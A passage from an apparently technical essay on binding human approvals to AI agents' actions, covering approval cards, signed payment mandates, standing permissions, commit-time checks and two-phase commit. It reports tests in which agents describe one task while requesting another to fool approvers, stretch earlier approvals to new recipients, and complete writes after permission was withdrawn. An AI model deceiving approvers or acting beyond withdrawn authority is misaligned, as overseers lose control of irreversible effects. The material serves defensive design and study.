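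The cards also made the models refuse 16% of harmless requests, compared with none before. Most of these refusals came from the test design, because the messages contained placeholder text that the cards showed and the agent's descriptions did not. Without the refusals that cited this text, the rate would have been 2%.

In another test, the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting something else. A simulated approver that compared the display with the task let through 54% of these attacks when shown the agent's description and 3% when shown the card. A simulated approver that believed the agent's words let through 54% with either display, because the card still included the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. Removing the box reduced this to 5%. The 15 language models did equally well with and without the box. No people took part, so it is unclear how a human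 supervisor would respond, but leaving the agent's explanation off the card avoids the risk.

The card also has to be complete. In a related test, 20% of attacks got through when the card showed only the payee and the amount, compared with 6% with the full card. The shorter card hid changes to an email's subject, text and additional recipients.

### What you see is what you sign

Digital signatures had the same problem long before AI agents. A person reads a document on a screen, but the computer signs a string of bits that may not match it. Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* traces the phrase "What You See Is What You Sign" (WYSIWYS) to two of the company's leaders in 1998.

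Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, argue that the phrase is wrong if taken literally, because a signer never sees the bits, only one possible presentation of them. They therefore compare what two people see. Let F_S be the process that displays a document to the signer and F_V the process that displays it to someone who checks the signature later. Their requirement is

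F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

where ≡ means that the two displays have the same meaning, even if they look different. It must hold at any later time and on any computer.

The supervisor who approves an action and the tool that executes it can interpret the same text differently. Suppose the approval card shows an amount as "1.500". A German supervisor may read this as fifteen hundred, while the payment service parses it as one and a half. The digests match, but the supervisor has approved a different amount from the one the service will pay. The card should therefore show amounts in the supervisor's own number format, with the currency.

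European payment law already requires a form of effect binding. For remote payments, the authentication code must be specific to one amount and one payee, the payer must see both, and any change to either must invalidate the code. Kodathala and colleagues model ASU on this rule, called dynamic linking, but extend it to every argument.

Weng points out two ways agents make the problem harder. First, in a hardware wallet, which stores the keys to digital money, a trusted chip can display a transaction that untrusted software prepared, but with an agent, the untrusted software usually writes the approval text too. Second, a bank transfer is easy to understand once the device has decoded it, but an agent may request a low-level command whose consequences are hard to tell from its text.

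### Signed mandates for purchases

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies effect binding to shopping. An AP2 mandate is a digital record whose signature reveals any later change. A checkout mandate covers the purchase, and a payment mandate authorises the payment. The shopping agent assembles both, then gets them signed through what the specification calls a trusted surface. Deterministic code must do all validation, even when an AI agent fills the role responsible for it, so a language model can't accept a slightly different purchase as close enough.

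The Universal Commerce Protocol, which can carry these mandates, uses the same steps as ASU. It requires software to put the data into a canonical form and the checkout mandate to contain the full checkout, including the merchant's signed authorisation, so the platform's signature also covers the merchant's. If the merchant later raised the price, the new checkout would not match the signed one.

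A user may also want the agent to buy something later without asking again. Eco, a company that explains the protocol on its website, describes how version 0.2 handles this:

1. The user signs an open mandate with limits, for example running shoes for at most $120. It names the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. When the agent finds a pair, it signs a closed mandate for that exact purchase with its own key.
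3. The parties that verify the payment check the closed mandate against every limit in the open one.

With an open mandate, the user never sees the final purchase. The signature proves that the user approved the limits, so any shoes within those limits count as approved, even if the user dislikes them.

When Kodathala and colleagues tested Google's reference implementation, its checks rejected every attempt to change what a mandate covered. However, they found two weaknesses outside the signature. First, the sample approval card shows the merchant's name, while the mandate identifies the merchant by a separate code, so two merchants with the same name can look identical. Second, a total budget is enforced only if the developer stores and adds up earlier purchases. Otherwise, an agent with a $120 budget could make two purchases of $100.

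Card companies don't yet routinely exchange information about what a consumer has authorised an agent to do. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* reported that EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, was developing a way for participants in a payment to see this information.

### Standing permissions

Many approval screens also offer "Always allow", which saves the supervisor from answering the same question repeatedly. With a single approval, the software can compare the digest of the request with the digest the supervisor approved. But a standing permission covers requests that don't exist yet, so the software has no approved digest to compare them with and can check only whether each new request falls within the permission's scope.

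A standing approval can cover much more than the person intended. If the supervisor clicks "Always allow" on a $480 refund and the software records only the name of the tool, the agent can then refund any amount to any account. Several of the flaws fixed in OpenClaw were of this kind, and its standing permissions now include the arguments, the working directory or the machine.

ASU builds the permission from the request that the person has just approved. Every argument keeps its approved value unless the permission explicitly frees it, and the gateway frees only amounts, up to a cap, and free text, up to a maximum length. It never frees recipients, accounts, file paths or web addresses. Each permission also has an expiry time, a maximum number of uses and a total cap. These limits make the largest possible loss easy to calculate:

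largest loss = the smaller of (uses × cap per use) and the total cap

If the supervisor approves up to ten payments of at most $50 each, with a total cap of $300, the agent can pay out at most $300 before the supervisor has to decide again.

Because ASU never lets the account vary, the shop could not use one such permission for refunds to different customers. The shop could instead redesign the refund tool to always pay the card used for the order. The agent could then no longer choose the account, and a standing permission for small refunds would be much safer.

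*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) uses a language model to suggest scopes, but deterministic software checks each one before the system accepts it. The user approves one, and a policy engine compares later calls with it.

Whether narrow standing permissions help depends on how carefully the approver reads requests. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, an agent tried to extend an earlier approval to a new recipient. With standing permissions, the agent's success rate fell from 20% to zero when the approver sometimes overlooked details. It rose from 30% to 70% when the approver often approved without reading, because one careless approval also covered later uses.

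### Effects that the command does not name

A developer can approve an exact command and still not know what it will do. Installing a software package, for example, often runs scripts that the package's authors wrote. Effect binding would not have saved Craig's files either, because the digest of the cleanup command would have matched.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Approval Laundering*, studied such gaps for coding agents. They sorted effects into six classes, including running a program, changing a file and using the network. An approval record covers a command if, for every run τ that the command could cause,

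Eff(τ) ⊆ Rep(*p*)

Here Eff(τ) is the set of effects in the run, and Rep(*p*) is the set of effects listed in the approval record *p*. The record must list every effect that happens, though it may also list effects that never happen.

They compared 111 approval records with what the commands did. They then checked how many gaps software could have closed before the run with more information:

| Information used | Records with a missing effect, all 111 | Records with a missing effect, 11 runs on public projects |
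|---|---|---|
| The approval record alone | 40 | 10 |
| Plus general knowledge of the command | 17 | 2 |
| Plus the project's own files and settings | 13 | 0 |

The 13 remaining gaps all came from test cases the researchers had built. Only eight of the 40 original gaps came with evidence that the run had received permission, and none met all the researchers' criteria for linking that permission to the effects. The study shows what approval records leave out, but it doesn't measure how often people approve something harmful as a result.

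Zhang and colleagues also prove that no rule can make up for missing information. Suppose a company allows builds that stay on the developer's computer and forbids builds that download code. Two projects use the same command, "npm run build", but only one downloads code. A rule based only on the command must approve both with the same probability, *q*. It is right with probability *q* for the project that downloads nothing and 1 − *q* for the other, so the highest accuracy it can guarantee for both is one half.

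The software can look for the missing effects in the project's files before it requests approval. In a test on 17 real workflows, adding predicted effects to the approval record reduced the number of unstated effects from 10 to 3. But the policy then requested another approval in 17 of 18 cases, including nine in which nothing happened beyond what the command implied. A stricter rule, which requested another approval only when the prediction added an effect, reduced the requests to 7 of 18 but missed two of the seven cases in which the command alone left an effect unstated.

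Operating-system limits on network and file access, like those Khan used with SoundGate, can block effects that nobody predicted. They can also be more precise than the six classes, where "changes files" covers both a build that writes to its own folder and a script that deletes a project.

### Exact text that a person cannot interpret

An approval screen can show exactly what the software will execute and still tell the person almost nothing. *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture* describes an extreme case. When Estonians sign documents through a web browser, the service provider supplies only a hash, or digest, and the signer cannot check which document it belongs to.

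Agents' commands can be almost as hard to read, especially when they are encoded or start another program. Weng's prototype decodes what it can and marks the rest as "uninspectable". To test it, Weng used two public catalogues, one of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs and one of normal commands:

| Result | 1,330 misuses | 28,798 normal commands |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a specific warning | 30% | about 9% |
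| Prompt marked "uninspectable" | 60% | 87% |
| No prompt | 10% | 4% |

A specific warning was more than three times as common for misuses as for normal commands, so it gives the person useful information. The "uninspectable" label was more common for normal commands than for misuses, and it usually meant only that the program was not on the prototype's list of trusted tools. A person who sees it on most commands learns little about which ones are dangerous.

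A longer list of trusted tools would reduce these prompts, but every misuse that passed without a prompt used a tool already on the list. Weng concludes that software that examines only the command can trade one error for the other but can't eliminate both. Weng's guarantee covers only the accuracy of the display and leaves open whether people understand it.

For business tools, developers can do more to make the text readable. The quiz in the UT Austin example identifies the student as 44301 and the questions by a digest. This is exact enough for a computer, but a teacher needs to see the student's name and the questions. The trusted component should look these up and include them in the action it binds. If it takes the name from the agent, the teacher is again relying on the agent's description.

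## What must be checked at the moment the effect commits?

Suppose the supervisor approves a refund with the right amount and account. Ten seconds later, the supervisor notices that the customer's photo shows a product the shop doesn't sell, and withdraws the approval. But the refund software has already read the approval, so it pays the $480. The order record is still at version 7, so checking it would not have revealed a problem.

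Santos-Grueiro proposes preventing this with commit-time authorization, which allows an effect only if everything that justifies it still holds at the commit point.

### One complete justification

For the refund, the rule requires five things:

- **A live grant.** Someone approved this exact refund, and nobody has withdrawn the approval.
- **Current premises.** The facts behind the approval still hold. For example, the order is still at the version the supervisor saw.
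- **Finished dependencies.** Everything that has to come first is complete, such as a fraud check.
- **An exact binding.** The order, amount and account in the request match the approved ones.
- **A permitted path.** Nobody has cancelled the run or branch that sends the request.

Different systems hold these facts. The approval service records withdrawals, the order database stores the version, and the agent framework tracks which branches are still active. Each system signs its own statement, so the agent can't forge one.

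A justification *J* is a set of such statements. Let *c* be the exact effect that the agent requests. Then

Valid(*J*) = Complete(*J*) ∧ Trusted(*J*) ∧ Coherent(*J*) ∧ Live(grant, *c*) ∧ Current(premises) ∧ Ready(dependencies) ∧ Bound(binding, *c*) ∧ Eligible(path)

*J* is complete if it contains one statement of every kind that the shop's policy requires. It is trusted if each statement comes from the system responsible for that fact, and coherent if all the statements belong to the same justification. The other five conditions are in the list.

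A refund can have several justifications, for example because two supervisors approved it. If *C* is the set of these justifications, the payment service may pay only if

∃ *J* ∈ *C* : Valid(*J*)

One valid justification is enough, so the refund stays authorised if one supervisor withdraws approval and the other doesn't. Some shops would want a single withdrawal to block the refund, because the supervisor who withdrew may have discovered a fraud. They would have to add "no supervisor has objected" to the premises.

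The rule also rejects effects that the approval never covered, as in 12 of the 17 advisories.

### An approval that nobody gave

The coherence condition prevents a fault that is easy to overlook. Santos-Grueiro explains it with a support ticket, but it works the same way for a refund:

1. A supervisor gives approval 3 while the order is at version 7.
2. The warehouse adds a report to the order, which moves it to version 8.
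3. A second supervisor gives approval 4 for version 8, then reads the report more carefully and withdraws it.
4. Nobody withdraws approval 3.

| | Still live? | Given for the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |

Suppose the payment software checks each condition separately. It finds that approval 3 for the refund is live and that a statement from approval 4 matches the order's current version. Both statements are genuine and up to date, so the software pays. But the only person who approved the current version has withdrawn that approval.

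Commit-time authorization requires a single justification that meets every condition. It is not enough for the software to check that each condition is met by some justification, because those justifications may differ. Each statement therefore carries the identifier of its justification, and the software rejects any set of statements whose identifiers don't match.

Santos-Grueiro used the proof checker Lean to prove that every effect accepted under such a policy has a live approval given at the current version. The proof assumes that the policy requires a premise and that the issuing systems are honest and never reuse an identifier. In a test without the identifier comparison, the software accepted a combined approval.

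All of these test cases were constructed, but GitHub had a related fault until 2023. It added up approvals from separate pull requests if their branches pointed to the same commit and had the same target. According to GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), a team could therefore merge into a protected branch without any approved pull request. An approval now counts only for the pull request on which the reviewer gave it.

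### Four ways to check

A developer can check nothing, check the order's version, reread everything just before paying, or make the checks and the payment a single step.

HTTP, the protocol of the web, has its own version check. A program sends the version it read in the If-Match header, and the server makes the change only if the record still has that version. The HTTP specification edited by Fielding recommends such conditions to prevent the "lost update" problem, in which one program accidentally overwrites another's change. Servers don't have to support the header, though, as Thomson (2025) confirmed on the HTTP working group's mailing list. A shop should therefore test whether its payment service refuses a request with an outdated version number.

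If the software rereads the order and the approval just before paying, it detects any earlier withdrawal. It can still miss one made in the short gap between this check and the payment.

A check is atomic if nothing can happen between it and the write. Suppose the payment service keeps orders and approvals in one database. It can tell the database to record the refund only if the order is at version 7 and approval 3 is live. The database locks both records while it checks them and writes the refund, so a withdrawal of the approval takes effect either before the refund and stops it, or afterward, when it is too late.

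The checks differ in which changes they miss:

| Check | The colleague refunds the order after the second reading | The supervisor withdraws before the second reading | The supervisor withdraws after the second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Order version, checked in the same step as the payment | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Second reading of order and approval | Pays | Refuses | Pays |
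| All conditions, checked in the same step as the payment | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The two withdrawal columns match what Santos-Grueiro measured with a ticket service and a separate approval service. Each combination ran 15 times, with actions prepared by five different models, and had the same outcome every time. The version check could not have detected the withdrawals because the ticket itself never changed.

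When Zheng and colleagues forced the record to change during the remaining gap, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same percentage as with no check. When the record changed at random moments, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe.

The waiting-time formula gives a similar result for the shop. If 50 milliseconds pass between the second reading and the payment, and a relevant fact changes twice an hour, the chance that it changes in that gap is about 1 in 36,000. A second reading therefore removes nearly all of the accidental risk for a small shop. A company that pays a million refunds would still expect about 28 wrong ones, and someone who can time the change could cause more.

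Santos-Grueiro built a program called CommitGate, which collects the signed statements, selects one complete justification and passes it to the service that makes the change. The tests used three small services and applied each form of protection to 12 authorised and 12 unauthorised effects. Rereading the record alone let 9 of the unauthorised effects through. An atomic check of all conditions blocked all 12 unauthorised effects and allowed all 12 authorised ones, with or without CommitGate. The protection therefore comes from the atomic check, and CommitGate mainly saves developers from rewriting the selection logic for every service. CommitGate added less than a millisecond to the decision.

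### Reservations between services

A service can check atomically only what it can lock, or what another service has promised to keep fixed. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested a refund whose permitted maximum was stored in a separate policy record. The researchers lowered that limit just before the write. When the target service atomically checked only the order's version, the refund went through in all 100 repetitions. When it also checked the policy's version in the same step, it refused all 100. The researchers timed the change deliberately, so the result shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it does.

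The approval service and the payment service often belong to different companies and can't share a lock. Santos-Grueiro connects them with a single-use reservation:

1. CommitGate selects a complete justification for the refund.
2. The approval service checks that the approval is still live and issues a reservation. It names the exact refund, the order version, an expiry time and a random number.
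3. The payment service checks the reservation and the order version. In the same step, it records the refund and marks the random number as used.
4. If anyone presents the reservation again, the payment service refuses it.

The payment service doesn't contact the approval service in step 3, so it can't detect a withdrawal made after step 2. In a test with a simulated clock, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 that was valid through tick 12. Someone withdrew the approval at tick 11. The reservation still worked at tick 12 and failed at tick 13.

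If a reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is accurate to within ε seconds, the refund happens at most τ + 2ε seconds after the approval service issues the reservation. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, that is 10.002 seconds. The approval service should therefore issue the reservation only after the supervisor has answered, so that it needs to last just as long as the payment takes, not the 90 seconds the supervisor takes to decide.

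A very short reservation can expire before the request arrives. When 16 workers shared one client program, a typical request took 342 milliseconds to get from the approval service to the other service, so almost none arrived within a 100-millisecond reservation. When each worker had its own client program, the typical delay fell to about 21 milliseconds, and at least 95% of requests for separate records arrived in time. An operator has to measure this delay under realistic load before choosing the expiry time.

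*CONTINUITY* (2026), a similar design, lists revocation among the facts that the software must check again before an effect becomes final. When Santos-Grueiro ran its published code, the code refused an action whose approval someone had withdrawn after the first check. But it carried out an action on a ticket that had moved to version 8, using a permit given for version 7, which CommitGate would have refused. A shop that uses two services and wants both protections needs either reservations that it can cancel or a protocol in which both services commit together.

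### What a withdrawal can still stop

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues that the meaning of a withdrawal must depend on how far the operation has progressed. In the refund case, a withdrawal stops the payment if no reservation exists yet. During a reservation it may come too late, and after the payment the shop can only ask for the money back. The "Withdraw" button should therefore show which of these situations applies, not just "Withdrawn".

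Withdrawing an approval is harder when the agent has passed work on to other systems. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has put a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. The operator cancels the task, revokes the agent's access token and sees the program exit. Even though all three steps succeed, another worker can still pick up the message and commit the reservation.

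In their remedy, the operator first records a cut, after which nobody can issue new authority under the old approval. Each service that could still cause an effect then installs a fence, which refuses any request that depends on that approval. In their tests, three runs that relied only on cancellation or only on the cut accepted a late effect, while all the runs with fences rejected it. If a service can't confirm its fence, the system reports the result as indeterminate. Many systems would treat a timeout at this point as success, which could lead the supervisor to believe the refund can no longer happen.

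### Holding the facts while a person decides

Checking at the commit point prevents a wrong refund but wastes the supervisor's time if the answer is already out of date. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, measured how often answers go out of date when several agents share a budget. In their basic example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits, and an agent needs a manager's approval to spend the last one. While the manager considers the request, another agent spends that credit, and the manager then approves a payment that the budget no longer covers.

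The test deliberately included competitors for the same budgets. When the software only checked again after the approval, every pending approval had lost its basis. None did when the software protected the budget during the wait. It can do this with a hold, which makes competing requests wait, or with a reservation, which rejects them immediately if too little money is left. This reservation sets aside part of a budget before the decision, whereas CommitGate's reservation carries a finished approval to another service.

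Protecting the budget slows other work under heavy load. With 64 teams, 18% of unrelated transfers finished during the one-second wait when the software only checked again, compared with 12.4% with reservations and 7.5% with holds. Peng and Wu attribute the difference to queues and database overhead in their prototype.

In the shop, a hold could stop the duplicate refund before it starts. The colleague on the phone would see that a refund for this order is awaiting approval and could tell the customer so. This works well when the wait is 90 seconds. If the request waits overnight, the hold stops everyone else from helping the customer until morning, so the hold needs an expiry time.

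### Do agents notice that they have lost permission?

If agents reliably noticed a withdrawal, strict checks would matter less. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 18 small tasks, each with two different changes. The instructions allowed the agent to change a record only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. When the agent's first preparation or write returned, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the status. These are the runs in which it completed the task without authority:

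| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Anthropic's service refused some of Claude Fable's requests under its cybersecurity rules, so the table counts only the runs it answered.

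The models are only partly to blame for the many actions completed without authority when there was no signal. In 22 of the 36 runs, even a more capable model could not have discovered the change. GPT completed 17 of these without authority and Claude Sonnet 21. In the other 14 runs, rereading the record would have revealed the change, but GPT still completed 8 without authority and Claude Sonnet 9.

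The notice worked because it reached the agent before the write. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures in that condition happened because Qwen requested the preparation and the write together, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only models that used it. GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet did so in 12.

Ordinary performance tests can miss this problem. Santos-Grueiro also withdrew permission just before the first change in three customer-service tasks from τ-bench. GPT, Claude Fable, Claude Sonnet and Gemma each made the unauthorised change in all three tasks. They still received full marks because the benchmark compares only the final database with the expected one.

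LangChain's approval feature gives the model no chance to notice a change made while approval is pending. The model reads the record and requests a write, a person approves it, and LangChain executes it without giving the model another turn. In 23 runs in which the owner changed something during the approval, LangChain carried out all 28 unauthorized writes. CommitGate's check, placed in front of the tool, refused all 28. LangChain advises rereading external facts after a long pause, but this helps only if the developer implements that step.

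An agent can continue its task after a refusal. After these refusals, the four larger models always read the record again before doing anything else, then made 19 authorised writes and no unauthorised ones. In a separate coding test, GPT, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet lost permission to publish to the live system. In 11 of 12 runs, the model followed a suggestion in its instructions and published to a test system, for which it had separate approval. In the twelfth run, the model stopped.

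One approved action can also make the approval for another out of date, without any outside change. All five models sometimes requested two writes to the same ticket in one message, and a person approved both at version 7. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, so the second approval was already out of date. For every model, LangChain carried out the second write anyway, while the protected version rejected it. GPT and Gemma then read the ticket and obtained a new approval, but Qwen grouped its requests again and never completed the second write.

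That refusal is useful if both writes are refunds for the same item, because it prevents a double payment. If one write adds a note and the other corrects an address, the person wanted both, so the refusal creates extra work.

### The cost of refusing every change

Lyu and colleagues distinguish a version conflict, in which a record has changed, from a decision conflict, in which the change removes the reason for the action. Their example is an £80 refund with a limit of £100:

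| Change while the refund waits | Does the reason still hold? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Yes | Update the name and continue |
| The limit falls to £90 | Yes | Continue |
| Someone corrects the record to show no defect | No | Plan again |
| The limit falls to £50 | No | Refuse |
| Another worker issues the refund | No | Refuse |

All five changes produce a new version number, so a strict version check stops the refund in each case. In the researchers' simulation, a version check stopped all 84,000 actions whose reasons still held. Their software, which checks only the conditions affected by a change, let all of these through and stopped every harmful action. But the simulation repeated only 15 different cases, and the researchers had written the rules for each. The result shows that the software applies complete rules correctly, but it doesn't show that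 developers will write complete rules.

Zheng and colleagues tested complete and incomplete rules. With complete rules, a check of the governing facts let every action through after a harmless change, while a check for any change in the whole system stopped every action. The version check stopped 80% of the actions. It did not detect the changes in the other cases because they were outside the record.

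The researchers then introduced five dangers that the rules didn't cover, such as an approval that expired during the wait. The check of governing facts let all five actions through. The version check stopped three of them, because those dangers had changed the record, but missed the two where the change was in another table. In one of those two, another job had started to use a file that the agent was about to delete.

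A version check therefore leads to unnecessary questions for the supervisor, while a check of facts allows effects that nobody thought to forbid. When an effect is irreversible, an unnecessary question usually does less harm than a missed problem. For a small refund, the shop could check the facts and accept an occasional error. It could also combine the two checks, so that when the version number changes, the software shows the supervisor what changed and asks for confirmation.

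A version check works only if the software keeps the version number itself. Zheng and colleagues found that when the model supplied the number, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Some models wrote a different number from the one they had read. If the agent reads version 7 but writes 8, and the colleague's refund moves the order to version 8, the numbers match and the customer gets paid twice. No unsafe writes occurred when the software used the number it had recorded. The models in this test were small, and larger ones may copy numbers more reliably, but keeping the number in the software takes almost no extra work.

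The wording of a refusal also affects whether agents repeat an unsafe action. When the researchers told agents only that the version had changed and showed them a possibly outdated copy of the record, the agents tried the action again 48.2% of the time. When the researchers named the failed condition and gave its current value, the agents tried again 1.6% of the time. The gate would block these repeated attempts too, but each one could mean another question for the supervisor.

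Strict version checks reject the most approved writes when many agents work on the same record. Santos-Grueiro sent bursts of 16 competing writes, each burst to a single ticket, with every write approved for the same version. On the cloud servers, exactly one write per burst succeeded. It advanced the version, so the other 15 approvals no longer matched. A longer expiry time can't help, because the ticket never returns to the old version.

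Suppose people had to approve these writes, and after each round all the unsuccessful agents asked again and received new approvals at the same time. Supervisors would give 16 approvals in the first round, 15 in the second and so on, for a total of 16 × 17 / 2 = 136 approvals for 16 writes. If the writes were independent notes on the same order, a check of the governing facts would require only 16 approvals.

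### Stale reviews on GitHub

Software teams make the same choice when they decide whether a code review approval still counts after the code changes. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes an optional setting that dismisses stale approvals. GitHub records the changes that the reviewer approved and dismisses the approval if they later differ, for example because the author adds code or someone merges a related change into the target branch. The team then needs a new approval.

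This rule is less strict than a version check on the whole project. Other people can merge unrelated work without affecting the approval, as long as the set of proposed changes stays the same. But even correcting a spelling mistake in the proposal changes that set and requires another review.

For large changes with many reviewers, GitHub can keep the old approvals valid but require someone other than the person who made the latest change to approve it. One reviewer can then check the correction, and the others don't have to approve again. GitHub still recommends dismissing stale reviews if a team worries that someone might add unapproved code to an approved proposal. A coding agent that keeps editing after a review creates the same risk without any bad intent.

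Teams also have to decide whether to accept out-of-date test results. The strict setting requires a proposal to include the latest version of the target branch before it can be merged. Each merge then makes the other waiting proposals out of date, much like the 16 competing writes, so the team has to run more tests. The loose setting requires fewer tests, but the team may discover after the merge that two changes don't work together. A merge queue avoids most of the repeated work by testing each proposal together with the latest target branch and the proposals ahead of it.

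By default, none of these rules apply to administrators. A coding agent running with an administrator's credentials can therefore merge its code without any approval unless the team turns that exemption off.

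## Can effects be staged and released only after approval?

When different services handle the approval, the order and the money, each service can prepare its part in a private or reversible form and release it only after a decision. This method, called staging, is standard in databases. Card payments and infrastructure tools use weaker forms of it, and research systems have begun to apply it to agents.

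### Two-phase commit

Gray (1978), in *Notes on data base operating systems*, described the classic protocol for this, two-phase commit. All participants first promise that they can commit, and then all commit or all abort. Suppose that the shop's order database, approval service and payment service support it, and that a program called the coordinator runs it. The refund then takes four rounds of messages:

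1. **Prepare.** The coordinator asks each participant whether it can commit its part of the refund.
2. **Vote.** The database checks that the order is still at version 7, the approval service checks that the approval is live, and the payment service checks that the money is available. A participant that can commit saves everything it needs to keep its promise, locks the records involved and votes yes. Otherwise it votes no.
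3. **Decide.** If every vote is yes, the coordinator writes "commit" to permanent storage. If any vote is no or missing, it writes "abort". It then sends the decision to everyone.
4. **Acknowledge.** Each participant carries out the decision, releases its locks and confirms. The coordinator repeats the decision to any participant that has not confirmed.

The commit point is when the coordinator saves its decision. If the supervisor withdraws the approval before the approval service votes, the service votes no and the refund stops. A withdrawal after that vote has to wait for the outcome. Two-phase commit therefore prevents a failure that CommitGate's reservations allow, in which a withdrawal succeeds in one service while the other still pays.

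In 1981, Gray compared the protocol to a wedding, where the minister asks both people and pronounces them married only after each has said "I do". A participant that has voted yes, like a bride or groom who has said "I do", can no longer back out alone. It also can't go ahead alone, because another participant may have voted no.

### A supervisor inside the protocol

The coordinator could ask the supervisor after collecting the votes. By then every participant would have guaranteed that the refund can go through, and the locks would have kept the relevant facts unchanged, so the supervisor's approval would take effect at once. But the participants would have to hold their locks for the whole 90 seconds, or all night if the supervisor had gone home. This is the blocking problem, and it is much worse when the wait is for a person rather than a computer.

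How much other work has to wait depends on what the participants lock. A locked order affects only the people working on that order. If every refund also locks a shared record of the daily refund budget for 90 seconds, the shop can process at most 40 refunds an hour. With a 50-millisecond lock, the limit would be 72,000.

Database manuals advise against such waits. According to PostgreSQL's *PREPARE TRANSACTION*, a prepared transaction keeps its locks, and leaving it prepared for a long time interferes with storage cleanup and, in extreme cases, may force the database to shut down. The manual also says the command is not meant for interactive sessions. Crunchy Data's *Two-Phase Transactions* likewise says the prepared state is meant to be very short.

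Long waits also cause more deadlocks, in which two transactions each wait for a lock that the other holds. Gray reported that deadlocks appear to increase with the square of the number of transactions open at once. If refund requests arrive at a steady rate, doubling the supervisor's response time doubles the number of open transactions and so roughly quadruples the deadlocks.

A failed coordinator blocks the participants in the same way, since they can't learn the decision. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, solved this with 2*F* + 1 coordinators, which can continue as long as *F* + 1 of them work. Three coordinators can survive the failure of one, but if the supervisor is absent, all three wait for the same answer, so the shop needs a deputy or a deadline for that case.

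The coordinator, not a participant, must enforce the deadline. If nobody has answered after ten minutes, the coordinator can safely abort because it has not yet decided to commit. A participant that released its lock after ten minutes could be wrong, since the coordinator might have decided to commit a moment earlier. A network failure can block a participant for an arbitrarily long time, according to lecture notes from the University of Washington.

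It is usually better for the supervisor to approve the refund before the coordinator sends the first message, while nothing is locked. The coordinator then runs all four rounds in a fraction of a second. If a colleague has refunded the order in the meantime, the database votes no.

During the wait, the shop can still reserve part of a budget without locking it, as in Peng and Wu's tests. For transactions that last days or weeks, Gray suggested that only those making changes at the moment should hold locks, while "sleeping" ones hold none. Other people can then change the same records, so the software has to be able to undo one change without erasing another. Suppose the refund budget is $2,000:

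1. The agent sets aside $480, which leaves $1,520.
2. A colleague pays a different customer $200, which leaves $1,320.
3. The supervisor rejects the agent's refund.

Restoring the old value of $2,000 would erase the colleague's payment. Adding back $480 gives the correct value, $1,800. This works because additions and subtractions give the same total in any order. It would not work for a customer's address, where the last change replaces the earlier ones.

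### Messages wait until the state behind them is final

Rollback recovery, a method for helping programs survive crashes, has a similar problem. The program regularly saves its state and returns to the last saved state after a crash, but this can't undo an email it has already sent. Suppose the agent decides on a refund of $480, emails the customer to promise it, and crashes before saving its state. After the restart, the agent has no record of that promise and may decide on $430 instead, because language models don't always give the same answer twice.

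Under the output commit rule, a message to the outside world must wait until the system can no longer lose or reverse the state that produced it. Without an approval gate, the wait usually lasts only as long as it takes to save the state. With a gate, a saved state can still be reversed if the supervisor rejects the action it contains.

Gray described a similar rule for databases. The system logs any action that it can't undo and performs it only after the transaction commits. If the transaction aborts, the action never happens. Each log entry has a number, so the system can discard duplicates if it replays the log after a crash.

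In the refund case, the email has to wait for the payment as well as the approval. Even after the supervisor approves the refund, the payment service may decline it because the customer has closed the account. In that case, an email released on approval would again contain a false promise.

### Authorising a card payment and capturing it later

Card payments have a form of staging that many shops already use. A shop first authorises a payment, which makes the customer's bank set the money aside, and later captures it, which takes the money. Suppose the customer asks the support agent to order a replacement for $480, and a supervisor has to approve the new charge:

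1. On Monday at 10:00, the agent requests an authorisation for $480. The bank checks the card and reserves the amount.
2. The supervisor sees the product, the amount and the time at which the authorisation expires.
3. If the supervisor approves, the software captures the payment. If not, it cancels the authorisation, and the bank frees the money.
4. If nobody answers, the authorisation expires. The period depends on the card network and the type of payment, and is often about a week.

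The authorisation resembles a yes vote in two-phase commit, but the bank's promise has a time limit. If the supervisor approves on the eighth day of a seven-day authorisation, the capture may fail, and the shop has to request a new authorisation, which the bank can decline. The time limit also prevents an absent supervisor from blocking the customer's money forever. A system that lets a participant release its hold alone can't also guarantee that a late approval will succeed, so its designers have to choose between the two protections.

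The shop should therefore set its own deadline before the bank's. If the authorisation lasts seven days and the shop reserves one day for failed capture attempts, the approval request should expire after six days. The approval screen can then show the supervisor the real deadline.

An authorisation is already an effect, because it lowers the customer's available credit by $480 and may appear in the banking app as a pending charge. A customer with $500 of credit left could spend only $20 while the supervisor decides. This may be acceptable for an order the customer requested, but an agent that authorises a card on its own initiative needs approval before the authorisation as well as before the charge.

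The original refund is harder to stage. Payment services commonly offer no separate authorisation for refunds, so the shop can only hold back the whole request until the supervisor decides. No money moves before then, but the refund could still fail after approval.

### Reviewing a saved plan in Terraform

Terraform, the infrastructure tool from the Grigorev case, separates preparation from execution without reserving anything. Suppose an agent wants to move the shop's order database to a larger server:

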